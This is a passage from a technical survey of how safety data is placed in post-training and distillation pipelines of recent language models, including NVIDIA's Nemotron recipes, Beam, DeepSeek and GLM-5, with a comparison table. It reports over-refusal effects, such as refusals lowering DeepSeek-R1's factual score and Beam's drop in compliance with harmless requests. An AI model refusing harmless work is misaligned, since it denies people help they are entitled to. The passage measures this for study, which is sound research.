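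NVIDIA's results also suggest why Beam's student copied its alignment teacher only partly. NVIDIA measured the fraction of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closed:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

Transfer from teacher to student ranged from 17% on a very difficult test of academic knowledge to 173% on terminal tasks, where the student overtook its teacher. None of these tests measured responses to harmful requests. Transfer was poor when the teacher had learned from data that the student had never seen, because the student rarely wrote responses on which the teacher's guidance was useful. On a test of professional work, a short SFT stage on the teacher's data before distillation raised the student's final score from 35.3 to 46.7. Developers who train safety separately should probably give the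 student some of the teacher's safety SFT before distillation, as Reflection did.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the SFT for these models mostly reused Ultra's safety examples, with additions on demographic bias and on dual-use chemical, biological, nuclear and similar topics. As a further safeguard, during the distillation of Super, prompts from areas with no specialist went to a frozen copy of the student from before that stage. The copy has no effect at first, but pulls the student back if its behaviour on those prompts drifts. This is replay without written responses, and it could be an easy way to preserve refusals as long as the prompts include harmful requests. NVIDIA also found that some abilities peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, so the stopping point may matter for safety too.

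The other NVIDIA recipes give less detail about order. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) assigns each SFT prompt a type of response that fits the safety guidelines, then filters the answers with a moderation classifier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a simpler form of context distillation, adding safety instructions to unsafe prompts, such as a template that encourages the use of helplines for prompts about self-harm. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses 4,000 of Nano's safety examples in an SFT mixture that also contains 822,000 conversations about tool use. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) lists safety among the aims of five rounds of preference training and RL, but doesn't assign it to a particular round.

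The table compares the recipes that clearly place safety data after SFT and give some detail about it.

| Model | Safety data by stage | Last safety data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO, over six rounds | DPO | Smaller model needed a larger share |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmlessness reward in the final RL stage | Final RL stage | Refusals lowered a factual score to 63.7%, from over 70% |
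| MiMo-V2-Flash | Separate safety teacher trained with RL | Distillation | Distillation results cover other abilities |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | About 135,000 SFT examples, some general RL tasks, agentic safety teacher | Distillation | Distillation results cover other abilities |
| Beam | 1.62% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples, 5% of its RL mixture | Distillation | Harmful refusals +8.3%, then −4.4%; harmless compliance −10.5%, then +9.9% |

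Of ten technical reports from 2026, eight name at least one training stage with safety data or a safety aim. Three of these are the reports on Beam, MiMo-V2-Flash and A.X K2, and the other five are from NVIDIA. The remaining two reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026), mention neither in their sections on the post-training pipeline. Because half of the ten reports come from NVIDIA, which reuses its own data, the group is a poor guide to industry practice.

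DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 almost certainly had some safety training, perhaps within their general chat data. Training for both also ends in distillation, so the same questions about transfer apply. DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage of its previous model with distillation from more than ten specialist models. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's model, describes a similar sequence with nine RL experts.

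GLM-5's final training stage is meant to restore earlier skills, which its developers found had gradually weakened as they trained for one objective after another. They used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers and took the prompts from the teachers' RL training sets. If safety data appeared only in SFT, the final stage would therefore contain few harmful requests, and the model might not regain refusals it had lost since SFT.
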